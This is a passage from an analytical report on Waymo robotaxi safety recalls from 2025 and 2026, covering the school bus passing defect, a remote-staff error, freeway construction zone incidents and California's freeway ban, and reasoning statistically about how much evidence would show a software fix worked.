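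| 5–17 November | Waymo updates the fleet in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the last car's update. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so it covered roughly 16 million miles in that time.

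The gradual rollout in August and September apparently did not expose the fault, since the first known event came after most cars had the release. Waymo's monitoring detected that event even though nobody had issued a traffic citation for it. But the engineers found the cause only in October, while investigating a rise in the rate at which cars passed buses with the stop arm out. The rise suggests that the earlier rate was above zero, so some cars may have passed buses for other reasons before the August release.

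NHTSA learned of the problem from the media. A video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car stop at a side street beside a school bus, then steer around the front of the bus while children were getting off. The Atlanta event also happened on 22 September, but neither Waymo nor NHTSA says whether it was the first known event, and their descriptions differ.

Every affected car had been running the fix for three weeks when Waymo filed the recall, so the recall took no cars off the road. It put the defect and the remedy on the public record, where others could check them against later events.

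### Waymo's position and the school district's

Waymo says the behaviour caused no collisions and that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working as the cars passed the buses. It links 12 citations from between 25 September and 14 November to the defect. Before deciding on the recall, the Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, called the recall voluntary and part of the company's "commitment to continuous improvement", according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

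The absence of collisions is weak evidence of safety. If cars pass 20 buses without hitting anyone, the chance of a collision per pass could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The true figure is probably far lower because the cars brake for pedestrians they detect, but that argument rests on the car's design, and 20 passes are too few to confirm or refute it.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on its buses and kept its own count of incidents. In an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, told Waymo that the agency knew of 19 incidents the district had documented. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving while children were traveling to and from school. Topka asked whether Waymo would do so, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall. Eight days later, the Safety Board decided on a recall.

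According to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*, the district told Reuters that Waymo refused to stop operating at school times. The district also reported that at least five of its incidents came after Waymo said it had sent out an update. Those five do not prove that the fix failed, because the rollout lasted until 17 November and some of the cars may not yet have had it. The district's report of another incident on 1 December is harder to explain this way, because Waymo had updated every car by then.

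### Incidents after the fix

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for an oncoming school bus before any other vehicle did. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation agency, reports that the car then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

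The car had stopped correctly and then moved because a person gave it a wrong answer. Waymo's recall had described a different defect, so its remedy could have worked as intended and still not have prevented this failure.

Whether the remedy succeeded thus depends on which safety claim it has to support. Waymo's recall supports the narrow claim that the software no longer puts clearing the way ahead of waiting for a school bus. Protecting children at a bus stop requires the broader claim that the car stays put until the bus has finished its stop, whichever part of the service might make it move. NHTSA had already taken this broader view in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It defined the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle" and asked Waymo when remote staff may let a car pass a bus.

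Five human drivers also passed the bus on 12 January, four before the Waymo car and one behind it. That supports the Safety Board's interest in human rates, but it also shows a weakness in using them as the standard, because a driverless fleet could match the average human driver here and still break the law often. The NTSB is investigating this incident and similar ones in Austin, and had not determined a probable cause when it published its account.

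#### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, which examines whether a remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the agency will also investigate what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA's opening document, RQ26006, refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and places "a majority" of them after 17 November 2025. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

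NHTSA's choice of 17 November avoids the problem with the district's five incidents, because every affected car had the update by then. But "a majority" of incidents after that date does not show that the fix had no effect. The cars drove with the defect for about nine weeks after the faulty release reached most of the fleet. There were up to 36 school weeks between the fix and the query, and by the spring of 2026 the fleet was driving nearly twice as far each week. If the cars met six times as many school buses after the fix as before it, most incidents would fall after the fix whether the rate had dropped by four-fifths or not at all.

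Waymo responds that it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March". This is encouraging, but schools were closed for much of the summer. A citation also requires somebody to record the violation and pursue it, and the first known event never led to one. NHTSA wants to know about incidents, which are more useful to count.

### What would have shown that the fix worked

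Suppose Waymo wanted to claim, with 95% confidence, that its cars fail at most once in 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses. By the 3/n rule, it would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure. A single failure would raise that to about 4,740, and five failures would raise it to about 10,500.

How long this takes depends on how often the cars meet stopped school buses. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for every car in the fleet, but it is not public. If, purely for illustration, the fleet had 1,000 encounters in a school week, 3,000 would take 15 school days. Allowing for Thanksgiving, the fleet would have reached 3,000 on 10 December 2025 at the earliest, the day Waymo filed the recall. By then the record would no longer have been clean, because the district had reported an incident on 1 December.

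Even a clean record of that length would have been weak evidence that the fix worked. At the assumed rate, the cars had about 9,000 encounters in the nine weeks with the defect, and Waymo links 12 citations to the defect, so there was at least one failure per 750 encounters before the fix. An upper bound of one in 1,000 would hardly distinguish a successful fix from a slight improvement. To show that the fix had cut the rate tenfold, Waymo would need some 22,500 clean encounters, which would take more than 22 school weeks, and it would probably have issued other releases by then.

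The encounters would also have to be varied. A hundred mornings behind the same bus at the same stop would be little evidence of how the software handles a bus seen from a side street, as in Atlanta.

Waymo can test the narrow claim better because it knows the mechanism. Its engineers could search the logs for every occasion on which the software calculated that the car was blocking a priority vehicle while a school bus had its stop arm out. The fix matters only in those encounters. If they make up one encounter in 100, then 3,000 encounters without a failure include just 30 tests of the fix, and it could still fail in nearly one in ten such encounters. Engineers could run many more tests in simulation by replaying the known failures and varying the position of the bus, the traffic behind it and the moment the arm comes out.

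To support the broad claim, Waymo would have to count every encounter with a stopped school bus, including those involving remote staff, and sort the failures by cause. NHTSA has requested nearly all of this information: the software version in each incident, the part played by remote staff, and the contributing causes. With it, the agency could tell whether a fix failed or worked on only one of several causes.

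### Closed freeway lanes and police signals

Waymo had similar trouble with freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operating procedures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) shows that Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June, began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June.

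Waymo says that the software sometimes failed to recognise a freeway construction zone and sometimes put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of the zone. The second fault resembles the school bus defect, in which the software also ranked a sensible rule above a more important one. However, Waymo does not tie the freeway defect to a single release, and the recall covers cars built from March 2022 onwards, so going back to an earlier version would not have helped.

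The problem continued after the fix. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, citing the recall documents. If those were the first since June, the cars had gone 14 weeks without one, and anyone judging the fix in September would have seen a clean record. That record would not have shown how many closed lanes the cars had encountered.

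California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November after two recent incidents. Three cars had entered a construction closure on Route 101, and another had tried to get past police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the Route 101 incident to 5 November, but the recall documents list three events on 9 November, which fits better with other accounts. The department called Waymo's driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents followed corrective actions Waymo had taken after 18 May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too.

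On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, described in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026):

- **Closed freeway lanes.** A car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries. It was still working on a remedy, and for now it keeps the cars off freeways.
- **Manual traffic control.** A car may respond wrongly when police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Waymo acted after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. It had finished updating the cars on 6 November.

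Keeping cars off freeways removes the hazard even if no one understands its cause. Waymo had no option that simple for school buses, because they stop on ordinary streets. The closest was to pause service at school times, as the Austin district wanted, but Waymo would have lost some of its busiest hours.

The California order lasts until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem, which will be hard to do with field evidence. KQED reports that the order covers testing as well as passenger service, so Waymo's automated cars cannot build a record on the freeways where they failed. Waymo could use closed courses, simulation, and recordings from cars with human drivers. It could also resume supervised testing on freeways in other states, where the closures may look different. The freeway record since June will not help much because it contains the failures that led to the ban.

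### Why the vehicle counts differ

News reports about these events give several sizes for Waymo's fleet. Most of the figures are right but count different things. Another recall, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (May 2026), helps explain the differences.

| Vehicles | Where the figure comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | School bus investigation, October 2025 | NHTSA's early estimate of cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system |
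| 3,067 | School bus recall, December 2025 | Driverless-capable cars that ran the affected software |
| 3,791 | Flooded road recall, May 2026 | Fifth- and sixth-generation cars |
| 3,871 | Construction zone recall, June 2026 | Fifth-generation cars able to use freeways without a driver |
| 2,895 | School bus recall query, November 2026 | Cars whose remedy NHTSA is reviewing |
| 4,488 | Both recalls of November 2026 | Fifth- and sixth-generation cars, apparently the whole fleet |

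The 2,895 cars in the query are 172 fewer than Waymo recalled for the same defect. Waymo may have retired some, but NHTSA has not publicly explained the difference. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes that some press reports put the November recalls at 3,871 vehicles, but that figure is from June.

None of these numbers measures how often cars misbehaved. On its recall form for the school bus defect, Waymo estimated that 100% of the vehicles had the defect because they all ran the same software, though most of them may never have passed a stopped school bus.

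### How the crash record stayed good

Throughout this period, Waymo could truthfully say that its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. At its average rate, the fleet would have about 12 injury crashes in the 18 million miles it drove during the nine weeks with the defect, compared with about 68 for human drivers over the same distance. If the cars illegally passed 50 school buses in those weeks, with a 1% chance of injuring a child each time, the expected number of injury crashes would rise by only 0.5. The reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would fall from 82% to 81%.

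For the children at those 50 stops, a 1% chance of injury would be alarming. It doesn't show in the total because the cars drive nearly all their miles elsewhere, where they avoid the ordinary collisions that human drivers cause. The lower total is a real benefit, but mostly to other people, and it doesn't justify leaving the hazard at bus stops in place.

Most of the incidents could not have counted against Waymo in the crash record, because a car that passes a school bus without touching anyone adds only ordinary miles to it. Waymo's approval criteria allow for this by treating traffic law separately from collisions, but Waymo still approved the August release. The published comparison excludes freeways, so the freeway incidents could not have changed Waymo's percentage even if a car had hit a construction worker in a closed lane.
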